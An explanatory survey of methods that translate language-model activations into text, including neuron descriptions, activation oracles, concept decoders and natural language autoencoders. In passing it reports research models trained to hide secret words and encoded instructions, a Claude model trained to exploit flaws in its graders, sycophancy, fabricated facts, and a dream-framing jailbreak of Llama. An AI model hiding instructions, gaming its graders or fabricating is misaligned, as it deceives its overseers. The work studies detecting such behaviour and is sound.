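Even the best model, with its large vocabulary, does only slightly better than the five-word scheme, although the same model writes and reads the phrase. Part of the error comes from choosing words inconsistently, which is vagueness in Lipman's sense. Given the same number five times, GPT-5.4 nearly always produced the same phrase, while Gemma 4 8B produced about three different ones. The experiment used only 26 different starting numbers per model, so small differences between models mean little.

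A reader can correct for a shifted scale by learning what a particular writer's words mean. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the numerical values people give to 115 expressions of uncertainty and used them to predict whether a model's answers were correct. The predictions beat chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but were worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems. Duan and colleagues then kept the models' words but refitted each expression's value to how often answers containing it were correct. With the new values, the words predicted correctness about as well as methods that need several answers to each question, so the words contained usable information that was lost when they were read with the human values.

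### From a neuron to a phrase and back

The main large-scale attempt to replace internal values with words has been to describe neurons. A neuron here is one number inside the feed-forward part of a layer, and it fires when its value is well above zero. Describing a neuron differs from describing one activation because the description has to fit the neuron's behaviour on every text.

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the task in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. The procedure has five steps:

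1. Run GPT-2 XL on many short excerpts and collect those on which the neuron fires most strongly.
2. Rescale the neuron's values to whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 10 is its maximum and negative values become 0.
3. Show GPT-4 the excerpts with a number next to each token, and ask for a short phrase that describes what the neuron responds to.
4. Give the phrase and new excerpts, without the numbers, to a model that predicts a value from 0 to 10 for each token. This step is called simulation.
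5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual values.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they have no linear relation to it. Bills and colleagues tested the phrases on a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts on which the neuron fired strongly. Most neurons scored poorly. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7, the level at which the predictions account for roughly half of the variance (0.7² = 0.49), and just over 1,000 reached 0.8. On random excerpts alone, 732 neurons scored above 0.7.

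As with reconstruction, a low score has several possible causes. GPT-4 may have chosen a bad phrase, the simulating model may have applied it to the wrong tokens, or no short phrase may fit because the neuron responds to several unrelated things. A high score can also be misleading. As OpenAI's researchers acknowledged and Šekrst and Geld repeat, a phrase can score well by naming something that merely tends to occur together with what the neuron responds to. Such a phrase may fail on other kinds of text.

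This procedure loses magnitude at two points. Rescaling divides each neuron's values by its own maximum, so a peak of 0.5 in one neuron and a peak of 50 in another become the same number in GPT-4's input. The eleven remaining levels can hold up to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits per token, but the phrase usually names a topic without mentioning strength, so the simulating model has to infer strength from how well each token fits the topic. A good correlation then depends on the neuron firing more strongly where the phrase fits better, which is plausible for many neurons but not guaranteed.

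### Which scores notice a lost magnitude

A hypothetical neuron responds to wind. Its value is 0 on three passages without wind, and 2, 6 and 10 on passages about a breeze, a strong wind and a gale. A reader given the description "wind" has no reason to distinguish the three windy passages, so they guess 6 for each. If the description is "wind, increasing with its strength", one reader guesses all the values correctly, while another gets the pattern right but assumes a scale half as large, guessing 1, 3 and 5 for the windy passages.

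| Description and reader | Guesses | Correlation | FVE | Correct on whether the neuron fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wind" | 0, 0, 0, 6, 6, 6 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 100% |
| "Wind, increasing with its strength", scale too small | 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 0.59 | 100% |
| "Wind, increasing with its strength", correct scale | 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 10 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Describing the values only as "wind" lowers the correlation, because the word loses the differences between a breeze and a gale. The second reader's values are all half what they should be, which doesn't lower the correlation, even though these guesses have a slightly lower FVE than those based on "wind" alone. Simulation scoring therefore tests relative magnitudes but not absolute ones.

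Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because a model has to predict a value for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues introduced tests for sparse autoencoder features that need less compute. In detection, a judge model reads the description and a set of passages and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each passage. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the feature was active on those words. Fuzzing can therefore catch a description that identifies the right passages but the wrong words within them.

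Both tests need only yes-or-no answers, so the description "wind" gets a perfect score. A tester could group the passages by how strongly the feature fires to check whether the description covers weak cases as well as strong ones, but this wouldn't test whether the description lets a reader tell a breeze from a gale. The tester could check that by asking the judge in which of two windy passages the feature fires more strongly.

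Huang, Geiger and colleagues proposed a stricter check in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They read a description as the claim that the neuron fires on all texts about a concept and on no others. Precision is the share of texts about the concept on which the neuron fires, and recall is the share of the texts on which it fires that are about the concept. If the wind neuron also fired on passages about rain, the description "wind" would lose recall but not precision. If the neuron didn't fire on passages about breezes, the description would lose precision instead.

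Huang and colleagues applied this to the descriptions that Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even descriptions with high simulation scores had high error rates. Huang and colleagues also replaced a neuron's value on one text with its value on another and checked whether the model's behaviour changed as the description implied. They found little or no evidence that it did.

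These tests reveal descriptions that are false or too narrow, which a good correlation on selected excerpts can hide. But they are no better than detection at revealing that a description omits the magnitude. Precision and recall depend only on whether the neuron fires. The replacement test uses the neuron's full value, but the researcher copies that value from the other text instead of getting it from the description. Only simulation gives "wind" a lower score than "wind, increasing with its strength".

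### Automated feature description in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work describes sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons, but the usual method is still to have a language model summarise the passages that activate a feature most strongly. The opening survey in *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists faults that other researchers found in these descriptions. Some are too broad, some miss the feature's effect on the model's output, and some fit too many features to identify one. Newer systems propose a description, test it on further passages and revise it. This takes even more computation per feature, and each new autoencoder requires repeating the process.

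Meng and colleagues' own method does without the passages. They insert a feature's direction into a language model and train the model to describe it:

1. They take features with published descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database, and use another model to filter out descriptions that the evidence doesn't support well.
2. They give the model a fixed prompt that asks for a description. At a chosen layer, they add the feature's direction to the activations at several positions in the prompt.
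3. They train the layers after that point to produce the published description, and leave the earlier layers unchanged.

Writing v for the feature's direction and n for the average norm of the activations at those positions, the addition is

h → h + α · n · v/‖v‖

As with the steering vectors described earlier, only the direction of v matters. The default α is 0.2.

A judge model decides whether each description agrees with the published one. The test used 1,000 features that were held out of training and met a strict quality standard. The best version, which used Google's open model Gemma 3 27B and features from layer 16, produced descriptions that agreed for 56.1% of them. The same model reached 1.2% without training and 41.3% with 1,500 training examples. Agreement was lower for smaller models and in later layers, dropping to 24.5% at layer 53. Meng and colleagues caution that each layer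 has its own autoencoder, so some layers' features may be harder to describe than others'. They also ran each configuration only once.

Published descriptions are themselves guesses from examples, so a verbalizer's description can match one and still be wrong. For one feature, Neuronpedia has "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the verbalizer wrote "forever". The feature was consistently strongest on the word "forever", so the verbalizer was closer to the evidence. Other examples show that the verbalizer's descriptions change with the vector. Adding the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and for coffee produced "love of coffee", and reversing the direction for "lessons learned" produced "lesson plan".

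None of this puts magnitudes into words, nor is it meant to. The input is a feature's direction, which is the same in every text, while the autoencoder computes the feature's strength in a given text as a separate number. Meng and colleagues did vary the strength, α, from 0.1 to 1, and agreement stayed between 53% and 56%. But they trained a new verbalizer for each strength, so the result doesn't show whether a single verbalizer could distinguish a strong feature from a weak one.

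The descriptions can also lose direction, which matters more for rebuilding the vector. Two features in the study have the descriptions "lessons learned" and "lessons", although the cosine similarity of their directions is only 0.09. If a reader sees "lessons" and picks the wrong one of the two, the squared error for directions of norm 1 is 2 − 2 × 0.09 = 1.82. Leaving the feature out would give an error of 1. A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem by keeping each feature's index and strength as numbers next to its description, but a text that contains only the descriptions has neither.

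## Verbalizers that answer questions about an activation

When features are described one at a time, someone must still combine the phrases into a description of a particular activation. A language model can do this, because its inputs are vectors and a researcher can give it a whole activation as one of them.

### Putting a vector into a prompt

A researcher can write a prompt that contains a placeholder, such as a question mark, and replace the placeholder's starting vector with an activation. The rest of the prompt asks for a description or poses a question, and the model writes its answer token by token. *SelfIE* (2024) does this with an unmodified model. Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues developed at the same time, is a more general version that can also transform the vector first or insert it at a later layer. Neither method involves training. The output is text to which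 the model assigns high probability after such a prompt.

An unmodified model can make some use of the vector because all its layers read from and add to the same residual stream. If an activation comes from layer 16, later layers can use the directions in it, and part of the vector will still be in the stream when the computation reaches them. But the vector first passes through early layers that normally receive token embeddings and have never processed anything like it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, identifies these unfamiliar inputs as the weakness of Patchscopes-style methods. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues found that unmodified models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about an activation, such as whether its source text was in English. They suspect that the prompt format was partly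 responsible, so the result doesn't prove that these models can't read the vector at all.

### Training on questions and answers

LatentQA, a method from 2024, fine-tunes a copy of the target model, called the verbalizer, to answer questions about the target model's activations. To create training examples, a separate language model writes an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about it. The target model then processes a conversation with the instruction in its system prompt, the text that tells an assistant how to behave, and the researchers record its activations. The verbalizer receives these activations and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to produce the prepared answer. In some examples, the activations come only from the user's message and the reply, so the verbalizer has to infer the instruction from its effects.

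The loss is the same as in ordinary language model training, the total surprise at the tokens of the correct answer:

L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁, q, h)

where h stands for the activations, q for the question and aₜ for token t of the answer. Averaged over many examples, this is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for a reader who has the activations and the question. Lowering it raises the usable information that the verbalizer extracts about the answers. No term in the loss compares anything with the original vector.

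In the toy weather reports, the activation for a hot and windy day is (3, 1). If all training questions are about temperature, a verbalizer can reach the lowest possible loss while ignoring the second coordinate. Adding questions about wind forces it to read both coordinates, but the answer "yes" to "Is it hot?" still contains no information about the wind. Training on a wider range of questions therefore improves what the verbalizer can read from a vector, but doesn't make any single answer more complete.

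The loss also encourages guessing. Suppose the activations don't show whether the system prompt mentioned a cat or a dog, and 70% of the training examples with such activations have "cat" as the answer. The verbalizer minimizes its loss by giving "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3. When it samples its answer, it writes "cat" or "dog" without any sign of doubt, because "the activation doesn't show which" was never a correct answer in training. This can happen with LatentQA because the model that writes its questions and answers works from the system prompt and never checks whether the activations contain the details it asks about.

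### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues kept this loss and trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

1. The first 64,000 are questions about system prompts from the LatentQA dataset.
2. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions based on seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
3. The remaining 600,000 ask for the tokens just before or just after the activations in web pages and chat conversations. Researchers call this task PastLens or FutureLens, depending on the direction.

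The third kind needs no labels, so one can generate unlimited examples. It also draws on more of what the vector contains, since a yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit, while 20 tokens of prose carry about 60 at the earlier estimate of 3 bits per token. The tokens to predict never overlap with those that supplied the activations.

The oracle receives between one and several dozen activations, each with its own placeholder, along with the number of the layer they come from. Swapping the placeholder's vector for the activation caused trouble in training, because the activations' norms grew 20-fold with insertion at the first layer and 100,000-fold with insertion at the second. Karvonen and colleagues therefore add the activation v to the placeholder's own vector h at the second layer, after rescaling it to the same norm:

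h → h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This normalization lets a single oracle read vectors with very different norms, such as activations from several layers or the difference between two activations. It also removes the norm from the oracle's input. The activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) produce exactly the same input, so no question to the oracle can distinguish them. Normalization does preserve the relative strengths of the properties within one vector.

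### Secret words and the traces of fine-tuning

The main tests use models that learned something in fine-tuning that isn't mentioned in their prompts. In the first, 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Karvonen and colleagues gave each model a prompt that demanded the word, took the activations at the prompt's tokens, and asked the oracle "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier technique that works on a model's internals. In another test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had learned to obey encoded instructions and keep them secret. The oracle recovered 59% of the instructions, against 52% for the best earlier internal technique.

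Methods that only prompt the model were harder to beat. The best of these had the model continue a sentence like "The secret is...". The oracle matched or beat this approach for the secret words and for a third kind of secret, the user's gender, but Anthropic notes in its summary of the work that the oracle did worse on the encoded instructions. In all three tests, the oracle had been trained only on activations from the original models, not the fine-tuned ones.

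A second group of tests measured how well the oracle's descriptions reveal what fine-tuning changed. Six models were fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. The oracle received the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and the original model on a harmless request for a joke, and described it ten times. GPT-5 read the descriptions, could question both models, and then guessed the subject of the fine-tuning. A grader scored the guesses from 1 to 5, and the average was 2, the same as with an earlier method that needs tuning for each task.

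A score of 2 means the guess identified the topic but not that anything was wrong with the advice. Karvonen and colleagues argue that higher scores may not have been possible, because only one of the six models behaved badly outside its topic. But the grading rule also gave a 3 for naming the topic and hinting that something was off about the fine-tuning, which would have been true of all six. So the descriptions conveyed the topic, finance or medicine, well enough, but apparently not that the advice was bad. They also couldn't have conveyed how far fine-tuning had moved the activations, because the rescaling removes the length of the difference.

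The last test of this kind used 100 invented people. The target models learned each person's favourite food, sport and other attributes from 500 short texts, and then processed only "My name is" and the name. Oracles for the open models answered open-ended questions about the attributes correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the oracles. The target models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, which is close to guessing. On a similar dataset, linear probes reached 25%.

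### The effect of more varied training

Karvonen and colleagues also trained oracles on parts of the data. Across twelve combinations of model and test, oracles trained on the full mixture did best in ten and were within the margin of error in the other two. Part of the gain comes from having more examples. To separate the effect of quantity from that of variety, they compared two oracles for Qwen3-8B, each trained on 400,000 examples. One was trained only on questions, while 60% of the other's examples were for predicting nearby text. The second did better on most tests, although it had seen far fewer questions.

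Variety also made the results more stable across learning rates. With only the LatentQA questions, accuracy on the user's gender was 91% at the best learning rate and 65% at the second best. Activations from halfway through the target model worked better for the secrets than those from three quarters of the way through. For classification, activations from the first tenth of the layers gave much worse results than later ones.

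### Vague answers, guesses and the wording of the question

Oracles have done worse on tasks further from their training. Researchers tried the published oracle for Qwen3-32B on the model's reasoning about mathematics, physics and logic, and a language model grader rated 49% of the oracle's answers vague or generic. When they asked the oracle for the result that the target model was about to give for a sum, it returned 10 and 12 for every problem, even when the true result was 138 or −8,369. It did better at detecting a weak steering vector for talking like a pirate, which it picked up before the target model's text showed any change.

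They also asked the oracle whether a word problem lacked information needed to solve it. The oracle reported missing information in 59% of the cases where the problem was complete. In 54 cases where something was missing, it never identified what. A question that mentions missing information or a secret word gives the verbalizer a subject for its answer, and if the activation contains no information on that subject, the training loss penalizes a plausible invented answer only slightly. Most LatentQA questions are about instructions that were present, so the verbalizer gets little training in rejecting a question's premise.

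A different team built AObench, a set of tests that includes sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), invented details, vagueness, predicting numbers, and explaining why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning. In one test, the original oracle received activations from a model's reasoning and had to say whether the model's answer was sycophantic. Its yes-or-no answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, largely because Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. But a language model computes a score for "Yes" and a score for "No" before it writes either word. When a sycophantic case and a non-sycophantic case were paired at random, the "Yes" score minus the "No" score was higher for the sycophantic case 83% of the time. The oracle had therefore extracted usable information from the activation, but nearly all of it was lost when the scores were reduced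 to one word.

Small changes in a question's wording can shift the point at which the answer changes from "No" to "Yes". The AObench team found that asking whether a response is "somewhat sycophantic" instead of "sycophantic" can easily change accuracy by 20 percentage points, while the comparison of scores stays fairly stable. Published accuracies often come from a favourable wording. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping test, used separate validation prompts to pick the better one, and reported its results. An auditor who doesn't know the right answer can't choose a wording this way.

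The AObench team also trained new oracles on text that the target model had written itself, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, and replaced the LatentQA questions. A language model read both halves of the target model's reasoning and wrote new questions about the second half, chosen to be hard to answer from the words of the first half alone. The new oracles were much less vague, but only slightly more capable and slightly less likely to invent details. The team cautions that language models are poor judges of vagueness.

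Giving the oracle more activations helped with complex questions. When the original oracle had to explain why a model was about to change course, its average score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with one activation to 2.10 with fifty, so much of the relevant information probably isn't in any single vector. Repeating the question also helps. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 47% of the time. When at least eight out of ten samples agreed, which happened in 19% of cases, the agreed answer was right 94% of the time. Agreement between samples partly recovers the probabilities that a single answer leaves out, but it can't correct an error that the oracle makes every time, as with 10 and 12.

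### What an answer leaves out

A researcher could try to recover the whole activation by asking many questions. In the earlier example where a tenth of the directions hold 90% of the variance, explaining a fraction of 0.7 of the variance takes about 445 bits. That means at least 445 yes-or-no questions, and more unless each answer is equally likely to be yes or no and independent of the others. The researcher would also have to know what to ask, which Anthropic lists among the method's limits. A sparse autoencoder can in principle reveal a property that nobody thought of, but an oracle is unlikely to mention one unless a question leads to it.

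Anthropic also warns that an oracle, like the verbalizer that worked out "bearable" in the toy example, may make inferences that the target model never made. For example, a target model may represent several facts about a user without representing that the user is Irish, and an oracle trained to predict nationality could infer it from those facts. Another problem is that an oracle can answer correctly because it has recovered the input text from the activation.

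### A list of concepts between the activation and the answer

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, split the verbalizer in two so that the question can't influence what it takes from the activation. An encoder turns each activation a into a short list of concepts without seeing the question, and a decoder answers the question from the list without seeing the activation. The encoder computes

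c = TopK(W·a + b)

where W and b are learned, c has 32,768 entries, one per concept, and TopK sets all but the 16 largest to zero. A second learned matrix turns c back into a vector, which goes into the decoder's prompt. Choosing 16 concepts out of 32,768 takes about 196 bits, and the list also holds a number for the strength of each.

Huang and colleagues trained both parts on web text, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target model. They cut passages into three segments of 16 tokens and ran the target model on the first two. The encoder read the activations from the middle segment, and the decoder had to predict the last one. As in LatentQA, the loss is lower when the decoder assigns the correct tokens a higher probability, but here the decoder receives the preceding tokens instead of a question. A second loss term pulls unused concepts towards current activations, because without it nearly a third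 of the concepts stopped appearing. They then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user.

Training covered 78 user attributes and left out gender and age for the test. With enough web text, the decoder answered questions about these two about as well as a LatentQA verbalizer that read the full activations. On harder tasks, the short concept list sometimes left out information the decoder needed. Huang and colleagues tricked the target model into giving dangerous instructions and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When they framed the request as a dream, the decoder mentioned the harmful action in 50% of cases, while all other methods stayed below 30%. With a more complicated trick, the decoder did more than three times better when the researchers removed the concept list and gave it the activations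 directly. These results, too, use the best of three question wordings, chosen separately for each method and trick.

The list of concepts lets a reader check the decoder's answers. Llama usually cites user safety when it refuses a harmful request, but when asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. The decoder might have invented this answer because the question included the word "itself", so Huang and colleagues checked the concepts and found one related to legal contexts among the strongest in 48 of 50 cases. They treat this as independent support because a separate procedure wrote the concept descriptions. The support is fairly weak, since the same description also covers full stops and references to future events.

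Better evidence came from a case where Llama claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects this error. When asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, but concepts related to dates were on the list of strongest concepts in over 90% of cases.

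## A round trip through text: natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle is trained only to answer the question it receives, so it isn't rewarded for mentioning anything else the vector contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed the questions. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the round trip from activation to text and back provides the training signal. Nobody needs to know in advance what the activation contains, and training rewards the description for including any property that moves the vector far enough. Anthropic explains that the method uses three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen, and the other two are trained as the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

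### From the activation to a text and back

The verbalizer's prompt is always the same. It asks for four or five short snippets describing a vector, and it contains a special token where the vector belongs. The researchers scale the activation to norm 1, multiply it by a constant α, and put the result in place of that token's embedding:

h → α · h/‖h‖

The verbalizer then writes up to about 500 tokens. It draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so a second run on the same activation gives a different text.

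For the open models, α is roughly the 75th percentile of the activation norms at the chosen layer, which is much larger than the norm of a typical token embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that such a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged. Each layer adds its own output, and an addition of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. The activation could then reach the later layers, whose weights can use it.

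To choose the scale α, they fine-tuned two verbalizers at each of several values, one with the correct summary for each activation and one with randomised summaries. They kept the value at which the two final losses differed most. A verbalizer trained on random pairs can only learn what summaries look like in general, so the difference in loss is an estimate of the usable information that the vector provides about its summary.

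The reconstructor receives the text inside another fixed prompt. It runs the prompt through the target model's layers only as far as the layer the activation came from, takes the vector u at the last token, and computes

ĥ = W·u + b

with a learned matrix W and a learned offset b. This affine map is needed because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, u is the state of a model that has just read a description inside a prompt. The target is the state of a model that has read the original text. Leaving out the later layers also makes the reconstructor smaller. In the collection *NLA Models*, published by kitft on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the reconstructor for Llama-3.3-70B has 47 billion parameters and the verbalizer has 71 billion.

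### A warm start from Claude's summaries

Training two unmodified copies of the target model against each other was unstable. The verbalizer had never received a vector from a late layer as a token embedding, and it produced nonsense. In some early runs, FVE rose even as the text degenerated, so the two models were evidently developing a code that people couldn't read.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut off texts at random points and record the activation at the last token. They show Claude Opus 4.5 the same text and ask what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. Claude lists the four or five features that matter most for predicting the next token, and the last feature always describes the end of the text. One passage, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off in the middle of "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's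 list includes the formal style of a historical chronicle, the move to a cabinet meeting the next day, and the need to finish the dynasty's name.

The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this warm start, the round trip typically reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude is given only the text, not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The summaries' format of short paragraphs with topic headings persists through all later training.

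### One training step

The second stage needs no summaries. If V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, training minimises

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², with z drawn from V(· | h)

over many activations h and descriptions z. Each step has four parts:

1. The researchers take a batch of activations from the target model.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns every description into a vector, and the squared distance to the original gives its error.
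4. Both models change at the same time. The reconstructor's weights move so as to reduce the error, and the verbalizer's weights move so as to make its better descriptions more probable.

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression, with the description as input and the activation as the target. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it outputs separate words, and the reconstruction error has no gradient with respect to a choice between two words. Its reward is the negated error. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the GRPO algorithm, which compares each description with the others for the same activation. In its usual form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each description's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

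In the toy weather reports, suppose the activation is (3, 1), for hot and windy, and the verbalizer writes four descriptions:

| Description | Rebuilt vector | Reward | Score within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A hot, windy day" | (3, 0.5) | −0.25 | +0.77 |
| "A hot day" | (3, 0) | −1 | +0.72 |
| "A windy day" | (0, 1) | −9 | +0.19 |
| "A cold day" | (−3, 0) | −37 | −1.69 |

Training makes the first two descriptions more likely by almost the same amount, so the verbalizer learns a lot about temperature from this group but very little about wind. If all four descriptions mentioned the heat and only two mentioned the wind, those two would each get a reward of −0.25 and a score of +1, while the others would get a reward of −1 and a score of −1. Dividing by the standard deviation lets a minor property count once the descriptions agree on the major ones. Descriptions of a real activation would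 seldom differ only in whether they mention the wind, because many properties vary between them.

The reconstructor learns from the same four pairs, including "a cold day" paired with (3, 1). This does little harm as long as the verbalizer mostly writes "cold" about cold days. But as with the invented countries in the first version of this example, the objective doesn't require the verbalizer to keep the meanings of words, or even to use real words.

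Besides the warm start, a penalty on drift holds the language in place. With V₀ for the verbalizer as it was after the warm start, one can write the penalised reward as

reward = −‖h − R(z)‖² − β · log( V(z | h) / V₀(z | h) )

The average of the logarithm over descriptions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current verbalizer and the original one. The penalty is high for text the original verbalizer would almost never write, such as a string of random tokens, but low for a fluent sentence that names the wrong king, so it does little to prevent confabulation.

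Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed this recipe for Qwen3-8B and published their settings in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They set β to 0.01 and limited descriptions to 150 tokens. Each step used 256 activations, with eight descriptions of each, so a 500-step run produced about a million descriptions.

### How much variance the text recovers

Reinforcement learning raised FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain took more steps than the last. For example, if going from 100 to 1,000 steps added 0.1, adding the next 0.1 would take another 9,000 steps.

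For Gemma-3-27B, FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 processors each. The model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, also by kitft, reports 0.752 for Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20, measured on the training data. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by the independent developer ceselder, reports that FVE for that model started at 0.53 and levelled off around 0.78 after 800 steps. These figures come from different layers and different texts, and each uses its own variance as the denominator, so they can't be used to rank the NLAs.

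One of Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs reached a score of about 0.8 using at most 150 tokens, which can carry no more than about 2,600 bits. Reaching the same score for a Gaussian vector of the same size with equal variances would take 4,760 bits.

A higher FVE doesn't always mean a more useful description. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of what a reader can learn from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the target models differ too much for a clean comparison. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar mismatch within single training runs. Scores on all their tests improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how Qwen had solved a maths problem and which period a piece of prose came from.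 They suggest that training may replace information that helps reconstruction little with information that helps it more.

### What the design leaves out

As with activation oracles, rescaling removes an activation's norm from the verbalizer's input. The reconstructor's target also lacks the norm, so even if the verbalizer could estimate it from the direction, including it in the description would earn no reward.

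Fraser-Taliente and colleagues normalise activations for stability. Without normalisation, an activation ten times as long as the rest would contribute a hundred times as much squared error at the same cosine similarity, and Gemma-3-27B occasionally produces such outliers. They had earlier handled this by taking the logarithm of the error before using it as a reward, and they kept the logarithm after introducing normalisation, although it was no longer needed for this purpose. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower but the descriptions were much better written at the same FVE.

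The norm is only one number out of thousands, and transformer layers usually rescale their input before using it, so losing the norm may often matter little. It matters more when the vector is a difference between activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's activations from those of a fine-tuned version and gave the result to an NLA. As with the oracles, the description can indicate what fine-tuning changed but not how far it moved the activations.

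An NLA also reads only one layer, and what it finds can depend on which layer that is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the models that grade its answers. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned the grading models. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the grading models behind them.

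Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer 28 activations from the same position, one from each layer between 8 and 35, while the reconstructor still had to rebuild only layer 24. The descriptions became better at revealing both a concept the researchers had added at layer 12 and six secret words that are easier to read in early layers. On the other tests, the extra layers helped little or not at all. Having the reconstructor rebuild several layers brought no clear benefit. Bazzani and Mossing note that the verbalizer may detect something in another layer but leave it out because mentioning it doesn't help rebuild layer 24.

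The restriction to one position is partly due to the number of tokens required. At 500 tokens per activation, describing every position of a 10,000-token transcript takes five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts. Describing only a sample of positions can miss information. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but descriptions of 50 random positions showed this suspicion less often than the transcripts did. Even descriptions of the positions next to the written remark didn't show it.

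Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the normalised activations of up to 256 neighbouring positions and describing the average. Whether this helps depends on how many positions carry the information. A secret word shows up mainly at the first token of the model's reply, so averaging dilutes it. When Qwen made up a fact in a report, signs of the fabrication appeared throughout the invented passage, and averaging made them easier to find until the window grew longer than the passage.

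They also gave the verbalizer the activations of 12 consecutive positions, with the last one as the target. Its descriptions then repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source text word for word, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. To test how well quotation alone could do, they trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system, so a short quotation could account for most of the score.

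### Cycle-consistent oracles

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Chalnev with independently developing a closely related method, cycle-consistent activation oracles. He applied it to the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. His warm start used about 50,000 activation-oracle training examples instead of summaries by Claude. The examples included questions about hidden instructions and prediction of nearby text. He then ran 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with four descriptions per activation and cosine similarity as the reward. A penalty kept the text close to what the unmodified Qwen would write.

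With descriptions of 128 tokens, the average cosine similarity between original and rebuilt activations was around 0.8. For vectors of norm 1, that means a squared error of 0.4. The variance of such vectors can't exceed 1, so the FVE was at most about 0.6.

Chalnev judged that the descriptions were often plausible but very lossy, and that they were usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the activation. In a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, the description at the word "She" got the general situation right but had Sarah giving away marbles.

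He also compared the descriptions with linear probes on the same activations. For the descriptions, GPT-5 read the text and answered a yes-or-no question.

| Property | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Sports news or not | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Positive or negative film review | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Language | 99.5% | 50.7% |
| Language, after training on multilingual text | 99.5% | 78.5% |

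The probes did better every time, but they had the advantage of being trained on each property separately. The result for language is probably due to the training data, which was in English. If every activation comes from an English text, naming the language can't improve any reconstruction, so training doesn't reward the verbalizer for doing it. The information missing from a description therefore depends on what varied in training as well as on what the activation contains.

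### Retraining with altered summaries

Another group retrained the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with the published code, but on 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. FVE reached 0.70, slightly below the original 0.75, and the group attributed the gap to the smaller dataset. They then repeated the training with different summaries to measure how much of the warm start survives.

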